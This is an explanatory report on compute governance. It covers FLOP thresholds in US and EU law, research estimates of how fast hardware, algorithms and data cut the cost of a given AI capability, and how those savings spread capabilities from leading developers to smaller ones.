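# How cheaper AI training and the spread of capabilities changed the priorities of compute governance

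## What compute is and why regulators chose it

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it needs. "Compute" means both that power and the chips that supply it. Governments do this when they require a licence to export AI chips, or write rules that apply only to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for regulating AI through compute. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. The paper identifies three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms, and the compute that runs the algorithms on the data. It argues that governments can control compute far more easily than the other two, because chips are physical objects, while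 data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy.

### Training, inference and the units

A current AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. In training, a computer repeatedly shows the model examples, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Anyone who has the finished weights can run or modify the model. Running the model is called inference. The computer combines a question with the weights to calculate an answer.

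Both activities consist of arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is a total number of FLOP, which is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, a number of FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020 that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand A100s would need about a year at full speed to reach 10^26 FLOP, a figure that appears in much of the law on this subject, and chips in real training runs operate well below full speed.

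Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. The research group Epoch AI therefore counts in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures use theoretical speeds, and performance in use can differ.

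One chatbot answer takes very little compute next to the training run behind it, but popular models give a great many answers. Sastry and colleagues reported that most AI compute went to inference, and cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. The leading developers use a smaller share for inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at roughly half for research and training and half for inference. Within the research and training half, experiments probably take more compute than the final training runs, if the pattern Epoch AI estimated for 2024 still holds. The training run, which the law came to measure, therefore accounts for a fairly small part of the compute a developer uses in a year.

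### From lithography machine to data centre

Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer at firms with tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The designers then send files describing the chip's layout to a factory, which builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon usually 30 centimetres across.

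Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all design AI chips, and nearly all of their designs are made by one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, to etch features smaller than a virus onto the silicon. The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. TSMC joins it to the processor in the final package. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes this memory as perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Huawei is the main exception to the reliance on TSMC. It builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

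The finished chips go into data centres, where fast networks let thousands of them work on one job. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Model developers often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Regulators can therefore also seek information from cloud companies, which know roughly how much compute each customer uses.

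### Four properties, three uses

Sastry and colleagues argued that compute has four properties that make it governable: outsiders can detect it, its owner can withhold it, anyone can count it, and very few firms supply it. They rated the other inputs to AI and the finished model on the same properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
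| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a building, permits and a grid connection. However, a satellite photograph can show only that a data centre exists, not what its computers are doing. Most large data centres do ordinary computing, and a determined owner could build underground at extra cost.

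Compute can be withheld because a chip can serve only one job at a time and whoever has it can unplug it. Nobody has that control over a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Chips are also easy to count because they come in discrete units with published specifications, whereas nobody has a good measure of how much talent a laboratory employs.

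Concentration strengthens the other three properties, because a rule that binds ASML or TSMC reaches almost everyone further down the supply chain. It could also change most easily, because it depends on today's market rather than on chips themselves, and the paper acknowledges that the market could shift.

A finished model is a file, and running one copy takes few chips, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy. Thieves can steal the weights, or the developer can publish them. Sastry and colleagues also noted that a single small use can do great harm, for instance if someone uses a model to design a pathogen and then shares the design. They concluded that regulating how people use AI would not be enough for the most severe risks, and that governments would also have to act during training, when a model still depends on thousands of chips in one place.

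They proposed three uses for this leverage. Visibility means knowing who is building what. Developers and cloud companies could report large training runs, cloud companies could check their customers' identities, and an international registry could track chips. Allocation means changing who gets compute, as the United States, Britain and the EU do by funding public computing for researchers. More ambitious versions would try to alter the overall pace of AI progress. Enforcement means using the hardware to make developers follow rules, for example by physically limiting how many chips can be networked together, or by requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run can start.

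Some governments already required reporting, but several of the proposed enforcement measures still needed basic research, and the authors disagreed about which were desirable. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeated the standard description of compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but objected that existing policies assume they are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

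### The case for a threshold

A government that wants visibility into AI development has to decide which training runs to look at. Regulators originally chose the largest ones.

More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts (a language model predicts the next word). Researchers have found that loss tends to fall with compute according to a power law, known as a scaling law. If the algorithm and type of model stay fixed, and data and model size grow in step, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion. Developers acted on these scaling laws by using more compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years.

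Lower loss, in turn, tends to make a model more capable, meaning that it does better on tasks people care about. More capable models also bring more risk. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help criminals as well as defenders, and people rely more on a more capable model, so its failures do more harm. New dangers are therefore most likely to appear first in the largest training runs, so those runs deserve scrutiny before smaller ones.

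Heim and Koessler defended this reasoning, although they thought compute was an imperfect guide to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. They considered compute "a very crude proxy for risk" but still supported using it, largely for practical reasons. A developer can calculate training compute before the run begins, so a rule can take effect before the model exists. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or design.

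The measure also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Assuming a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. The measure is hard to game, too. A developer might tune a model to score just under the limit on some test without making it much less useful, but cutting training compute weakens the model if training methods stay the same.

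The compute threshold was meant to work only as a first filter. Crossing it should lead to notification and closer study, and the results should determine which safeguards a model needs. The EU's Digital Services Act already takes this approach to online platforms. It requires risk assessments from those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not they are harmful.

### The first thresholds in law

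The United States adopted a threshold first. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and section 4.2 set the threshold at 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). Companies that were training a model above that threshold, or planned to, had to tell the government, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations.

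A separate rule required anyone who acquired a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. It applied to clusters in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s, counting 8-bit operations. Colossus 2 is about thirty times that size. A cluster at the threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

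No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when the order came out, so the general threshold was set beyond the frontier, the field's term for the most capable models of the day and the few developers who make them. The order is no longer in force; AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

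The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at the level of frontier models. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may argue that the model poses no such risk despite the compute.

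A few models, probably including OpenAI's GPT-4, were already over this line in July 2024. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass the American figure of 10^26.

The drafters of both laws expected the thresholds to become outdated. The executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for reasons such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Updates do not fully solve the problem, because a FLOP threshold ties a level of risk to the amount of compute that a certain capability needed at the time of drafting, and that amount falls as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimates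 that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU threshold. A developer who matched GPT-4's capabilities with a third of the compute would need only 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption would not apply to the new model.

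## Why a given AI capability keeps getting cheaper

The cost of a training run is the number of operations multiplied by the price of each one. For a given capability, both keep falling because chip makers sell more computing per dollar and researchers learn to reach the same result with fewer operations.

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, is a small example of both. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, puts its original training cost at about $43,000. His project nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100 chips, for $73. That is a 600-fold saving, or about 2.5-fold a year for seven years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests, only as a plausibility check, that the saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms,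 2.5 from code that uses the chips more fully, and 8 from better training text.

### Cheaper chips

Since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. But it hardly changed through the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips.

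Cheaper chips reduce the cost of a training run but not the amount of computation it uses, so only better software can bring a model under a FLOP threshold.

Gains from better chips are hard to separate from gains from better algorithms. New chips often gain speed by rounding numbers more coarsely, and engineers then have to rework the training method so that the model tolerates the rounding. A developer could count the same saving twice, once as better hardware and again as a better algorithm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that improved methods produced a gain of about 4-fold a year, and Byrnes suspects that this figure includes some double-counting.

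### Two ways to measure software efficiency

Software efficiency is how little training compute a given capability needs. Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, explains it with a graph of capability (vertical axis) against training compute (horizontal axis). Each set of training methods traces a rising line, and a better set shifts the line to the left. A threefold shift lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the compute. Many papers call this shift "algorithmic progress", but Ho thinks the name is misleading because better training data also shifts the line.

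Nobody has trained a 2026-sized model with the methods of 2019, and data on each year's methods is missing for most model sizes. Researchers therefore have to infer how much the methods improved from the models that companies happened to build.

A simple way to estimate how fast the compute needed for a capability falls is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fit a line through their compute and release dates. The slope gives the yearly reduction. Hernandez and Brown did something similar for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 model, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

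*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) applied this approach to language models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate line for each of twelve score levels. The median line showed a 16-fold drop in compute a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with more data was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

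The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, so neither summary deserves much confidence. The steepest line begins with Grok-3, which took an enormous amount of compute to train. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Errors in the compute estimates also distort the results more than usual, because the approach always selects the model trained with the least compute at each level. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200-fold a year, largely because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

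Still, the fast result does not depend on one or two unusual models. When Scher removed Grok-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also suggests a fast pace, about 40-fold a year. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months after the older model's release, with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

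A more serious worry is that the scores may not reflect general capability, because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks themselves. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which raises their scores but moves part of the cost from training to use. A commenter on Scher's post raised both objections. Scher agreed that training for benchmarks was an important limit but did not consider the shift in cost a major concern, because running a model on a task usually costs little. Scher's overall guess was a 20-fold saving a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

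The other approach is to assume a formula that links performance, compute and time, and fit its parameters to data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this for 230 models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Their formula predicts a model's loss from its size, its amount of training data and its date. They concluded that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a factor of nearly 3 a year and 22,000 over the whole period. This estimate, the most widely cited, covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions or reason.

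A formula uses more of the data than a line does, but the estimate is reliable only if the formula is right. This one treats all developers as equally good at any given date, which Ho, one of its creators, now calls "clearly false". If the companies with the most compute also had the best methods, the formula can attribute the effect of better methods to compute, or the reverse. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. After an update to the data, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

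A 2025 follow-up by Ho and others avoided some of these problems, but it depended on measuring how much capability rises when compute grows and methods stay the same. Only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series, were suitable for that measurement. The main result was 6-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 depending on which models the researchers used.

In February 2026 Ho reviewed these and other studies and gave a best guess of a 10-fold saving a year for all stages of training combined, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The lower bound is better supported than the best guess, because studies using different methods and datasets repeatedly find a saving of several times a year, but their estimates of its size rarely match.

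### Savings that grow with the size of the run

If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, the methods used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as those used for GPT-2 almost six years earlier. This is odd because the two models have broadly similar designs. Ho sees two plausible explanations: some improvements save more compute in larger training runs, and much of the progress came from data.

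In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on the effect of model size. They took a very small modern language model and replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time, to see how much compute each improvement saved. Most saved little, including the popular SwiGLU component, which gave a 1.17-fold gain. The savings also did not multiply when combined. Four changes that should together have given a 3.4-fold gain gave only a 1.3-fold gain when the researchers reversed them all at once.

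They then compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which was standard before it. They trained both at a range of sizes. If an LSTM trained with compute C reaches a loss of a × C^(−α), and a Transformer reaches b × C^(−β), then the Transformer can match the LSTM with less compute by a factor of

(a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

When α and β are equal, the saving does not depend on C. In the experiments, the Transformer had a larger β, so the saving grows with C. In the paper's first version, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A revision raised these figures to 7.9 and 29. In both versions, a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by roughly 2.5.

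Extending the lines in the paper's first version to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, close to the statistical model's estimate. The revised paper extends them only to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for the largest training runs of 2023, which gives a gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. That gain is the product of three factors: 352 from the switch to the Transformer, 3.7 from a better balance between model size and amount of data, which DeepMind published in 2022 as Chinchilla, and 2.6 from everything else.

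These totals require a lot of extrapolation. The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs used less than 10^17, so the trend lines extend at least five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM data. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that large LSTMs might work better with settings not yet found. The finding that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs is better supported than the totals, because an earlier study of speech models also found this.

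If the finding is right, the historical rate partly reflects savings relative to a hypothetical model that nobody built. A Transformer in 2023 was far more efficient than an equally capable LSTM would have been, but a developer trying to match GPT-4 already had the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that use mixture-of-experts, a technique that activates only part of the model for each word. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it does not improve after the first model when compared with ordinary Transformers, over which the paper assumes a constant twofold saving. We therefore cannot infer from the rapid progress since 2012 how quickly the cost of a 2026 capability will fall. Scher's lines are a better guide because they start from models that existed.

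Past algorithmic progress looks much slower for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms improved training efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor density, would deliver over the same period. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses numbers from the first version of their paper and finds a gain of 21,400-fold for developers who kept up with the largest runs and 155-fold for those who stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

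However, 10^18 FLOP is very little compute and costs about 70 cents at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed. At that price, a company with $1 million could buy more than 10^24 FLOP, which is well within the range where the Transformer's advantage is very large. Scale dependence matters to such a company only if the next improvements need more compute than it can buy.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports some evidence that the largest savings in training compute come from changes that work best at large scale. Josephson's team tested several improvements on a reduced version of GPT-2. Three that help at any size gave a combined saving of 3.5-fold, whereas published estimates for the most important scale-dependent changes are 10-fold to 50-fold at large scale. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer with a moderate budget can use such changes. Its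 final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Llama 3.1-405B, and Josephson attributes the result mainly to techniques that work best in large models.

### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data accounts for most of the improvement in AI models that growth in compute doesn't explain, and that calling this improvement "algorithmic progress" is therefore misleading. Early language models learned from loosely selected web pages. Developers now filter the web heavily, pay experts to write examples, and generate more text with other models.

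Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much newer training text and newer model-building recipes each reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Making both changes cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which is much less than the two separate reductions multiplied together.

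These gains may shrink as models grow, whereas the Transformer's gains grew. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from having low-quality text removed from its training data. A large model can absorb that text and may do better with more data, even if the average quality is lower. Patel and Han did not test this on larger models. If they are right, small developers have gained more from better data than from better designs, and at little expense, because the datasets in this experiment are free to download.

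The leading developers also have data that others cannot download. Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on practice environments where models learn to complete tasks. A smaller developer can avoid part of this expense through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Data may also explain why, as Ho observes, capabilities rose over the preceding year although training compute grew little, which scale dependence cannot explain.

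The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Evidence | Yearly saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Statistical model, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3-fold |
| Scher | Lines through models from 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median), 60-fold (weighted average) |
| Ho | Judgement based on earlier studies, all training | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |
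| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Experiments up to 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |

The two lowest figures come from experiments, which control conditions better than the observational studies but leave out much of what developers do. Neither figure accounts for reasoning training or distillation, two techniques that can help a developer match an existing model. For the cost of catching up, 3-fold is therefore a cautious assumption and 10-fold is a reasonable central one.

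### The price of using a model

News about falling AI costs usually concerns the price of using a trained model, not the cost of training one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

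The price of a capability falls fastest when it is new, by a factor of 75 a year. Two years later, the decline has slowed to a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up.

Part of the fall in prices therefore reflects competition rather than changes in technology. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the two. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell between 5-fold and 10-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. To limit the effect of competition, they then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so no single seller can charge much above cost. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the price still fell about 3-fold a year. Even so, the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because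 people wanted the newest models, which were larger and reasoned for longer.

Training costs and prices can move in opposite directions. A small model is cheap to run, so developers often train one on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only expense. Patel and Han say that frontier models get up to 100 times the efficient amount. Developers recover the cost of the extra training because each answer is cheaper to produce. With reasoning models, developers save on training but spend more on each answer. One estimate treats the change to reasoning as equivalent to ten times as much pre-training compute.

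The cost of buying a model's answers and the cost of training a comparable model also matter for different people. A company can refuse to serve someone who buys answers, but no company can cut off access for someone who trains their own model, because they have the weights.

### A $100 million capability three years later

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run, and others later want to match the result. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and software s-fold, the cost after t years is

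$100 million ÷ (1.49 × s)^t.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $67 million | $45 million | $30 million |
| 2-fold | $34 million | $11 million | $3.8 million |
| 3-fold | $22 million | $5.0 million | $1.1 million |
| 10-fold | $6.7 million | $450,000 | $30,000 |

Improvements in chips alone reduce the cost of the run to $30 million in three years, which is still far too much for most organisations. If better software also cuts the cost 3-fold a year, a modest company could afford the run. If it cuts the cost 10-fold a year, many individuals could too. After three years, the costs under these two assumptions differ by a factor of 37, and the evidence does not rule out either assumption.

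The evidence gives less support to the highest estimates, at least over several years. If the saving continued at Scher's 60-fold a year, the $100 million run would cost about $140 after three years. The cost of training GPT-2 actually fell about 2.5-fold a year from chips and software combined, and at that rate the same run would cost $6.4 million after three years. But GPT-2 was a small model with no reasoning training, and nobody knows whether the cost of a recent frontier model will fall at the same rate.

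The calculation also covers only the final training run. It leaves out salaries, data and the experiments needed to find methods that work, and it assumes that the whole cost falls as fast as chip prices, although the cost of electricity and buildings may not. With costs falling 10-fold a year, $30,000 would pay for the run only if the developer already knew which methods to use.

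## Who benefits when training gets cheaper

Cheaper training lets smaller developers afford existing capabilities. It also lets the largest developers get more from the same budget, so it does not necessarily close the gap between the two groups.

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) first made this argument about data. It examined the idea that if AI systems could learn from less data, companies with little data would catch up with those that had a lot, and found it only partly right. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applied the same reasoning to spending on training compute.

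### The formula and its two effects

Pilz and colleagues write the performance of an AI model as

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Here i is the number of dollars a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts those dollars into operations and depends on the price and speed of chips. The function f_a converts those operations into performance and depends on software efficiency. The result, p, is a direct measurement of performance, such as a language model's loss, scored so that higher is better. Together the two functions give compute efficiency, the performance per dollar spent on training. The formula assumes the developer has enough data.

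Performance rises smoothly with spending, but a capability, such as solving coding problems, may appear quite suddenly once performance passes some level.

When chips get cheaper or training methods improve, a developer who spends the same amount as before gets a better model. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. Matching last year's performance also becomes cheaper, which is the access effect. It follows from the performance effect if performance always rises with spending and does so without jumps, because some smaller budget must then buy exactly what a given budget bought last year. The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

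To put dates on these effects, assume that compute efficiency grows by the same factor g every year for everyone. A developer with budget B can then match what a larger budget A first bought after

t = ln(A/B) ÷ ln(g) years.

Only the ratio of the two budgets matters, not their size.

### Three budgets

In a hypothetical example, a leading developer spends $1 billion on a training run, a company spends $10 million and a research group spends $100,000. The largest figure is realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that computing for current frontier training runs costs about $500 million and projects $1–10 billion for the next generation. Compute efficiency in the example grows 4.5-fold a year, which combines the 1.49-fold gain from chips with a cautious 3-fold gain from software.

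In year 0, the leading developer spends its $1 billion and obtains a new capability. The company, with a hundredth of the money, can train a model with the same capability after 3.1 years. The research group, with a ten-thousandth of the money, needs 6.1 years. The table shows what each unchanged budget buys, measured by what the same performance would have cost in year 0.

| Yearly budget | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
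|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer, $1 billion | $1 billion | $91 billion | $8.3 trillion |
| Company, $10 million | $10 million | $911 million | $83 billion |
| Research group, $100,000 | $100,000 | $9.1 million | $830 million |

By the time the company obtains the original capability, the leading developer is training models that would have cost about $100 billion in year 0. The company stays three years behind as long as the budgets stay the same.

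These dates depend heavily on the uncertain rate of software progress. If software efficiency grows 10-fold a year, the company needs 1.7 years and the research group needs 3.4. If it grows only 2-fold a year, they need 4.2 and 8.4 years.

The calculation also assumes that everyone trains on new chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, points out that better software improves all installed chips, while better hardware improves only new purchases. A group that keeps its old cluster would therefore gain 3-fold a year and need 4.2 years to make up a hundredfold difference.

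### When the leader spends more every year

Leading developers have increased their training budgets. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gave an older estimate of 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

Higher spending by the leader does not delay the spread of the original capability. The company still reaches it after 3.1 years, because the target has not moved. But each later capability takes longer to spread, because the leader reached it with a larger budget. If the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year and the company's does not grow at all, the delay for a capability that the leader first reaches in year t is

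3.1 + 0.83t years.

Each year of growth adds about ten months to the company's lag behind the leader. The company needs another 5.6 years to match a capability that the leader reaches in year 3. At the older growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, each year adds about seven months to the lag.

The leader's training budget cannot keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long. Starting from $1 billion, a training run would cost $43 billion in year 3 and $1.8 trillion in year 6. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If the leader's budget stops growing, so does the delay, but the delay shrinks again only if the other budgets rise or efficiency improves faster.

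Real models show both the access effect and the leaders' growing use of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% (corrected for guessing) fell 50-fold. Meanwhile, the best score rose from 30% to 85%, and larger training runs alone could explain all of the increase.

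The size of those runs is uncertain. Mertens and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. Companies rarely publish such figures, so the study used an outside website's estimates for the large proprietary models. When the researchers left those estimates out, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

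### Ceilings and diminishing returns

In the example above, the leader can always turn more compute into something useful, but some tasks have a ceiling beyond which better performance adds little. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth almost nothing. Learning rare words would not improve a voice-controlled device that needs to recognise only a fixed set of commands. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, the performance effect stops helping it, while the access effect continues to help everyone else.

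Returns to compute diminish even without an obvious ceiling. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer that raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000. It uses a scaling law in which loss approaches a fixed minimum as compute grows. The gap in loss starts at zero, widens, and then narrows as both developers approach the minimum. With the paper's main settings, the gap peaks a little over three years after the two budgets were equal. With an older scaling law, it peaks after about ten years.

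Loss is hard to translate into usefulness, however, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out which measures make the gap disappear. Suppose one developer's effective compute (its actual compute multiplied by gains in software efficiency) grows by a factor of b each year and another's by a smaller factor, a. If the measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the gap eventually vanishes because neither developer can pass the limit. If the measure rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap after t years includes t × (log b − log a), which grows forever. If it rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, the gap settles at a constant. An unbounded measure must grow more slowly than this for the gap to close, provided that its growth is reasonably regular.

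Many capabilities can be measured in either way. Suppose one engineer checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. The success rate cannot exceed 100%, so cheap models will eventually serve this engineer almost as well as expensive ones. Another engineer wants to hand over the longest possible project, and there the leader's advantage can keep growing. Tucker and colleagues gave a similar example, in which raising a system's success rate by 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, increases the expected number of tasks it completes before its first error from 99 to 999.

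Fogelson and colleagues estimate that, under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. The leading developer in the example, with a hundred times the company's budget, would therefore have slightly less than half the company's error rate at each step of a task. If a task fails whenever one step fails, the leader's model could handle tasks about twice as long. This advantage would last, but it is much smaller than the difference in spending. The estimate is theoretical and covers ordinary pre-training, so it may not hold for models that also learn by practising tasks.

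These are also long-run results. A gap that eventually closes may first widen for years, and Fogelson and colleagues do not predict when it will close for any particular capability.

### When a small lead is worth a lot

In direct competition, the best model may win most of the reward even if it is only slightly better. Pilz and colleagues point to algorithmic trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can be profitable, and to court cases, where the aim is to defeat an opponent's argument. If all developers benefit equally from better compute efficiency, their ranking does not change and the same developer keeps winning.

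Chess shows how a capability can spread widely and still favour the leader in competition. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human player, so a larger computer doesn't help someone who only wants to beat humans, though it may still help against other chess programs.

Companies also differ in how much they earn from the same improvement. If better software raises user engagement by 5%, a company with a billion users gains far more than one with a thousand. Tucker and colleagues expected established AI companies to have more customers and products, and so to benefit more from improvements available to all. A company may also attract customers while it has the best model and keep them after competitors catch up, because switching is inconvenient.

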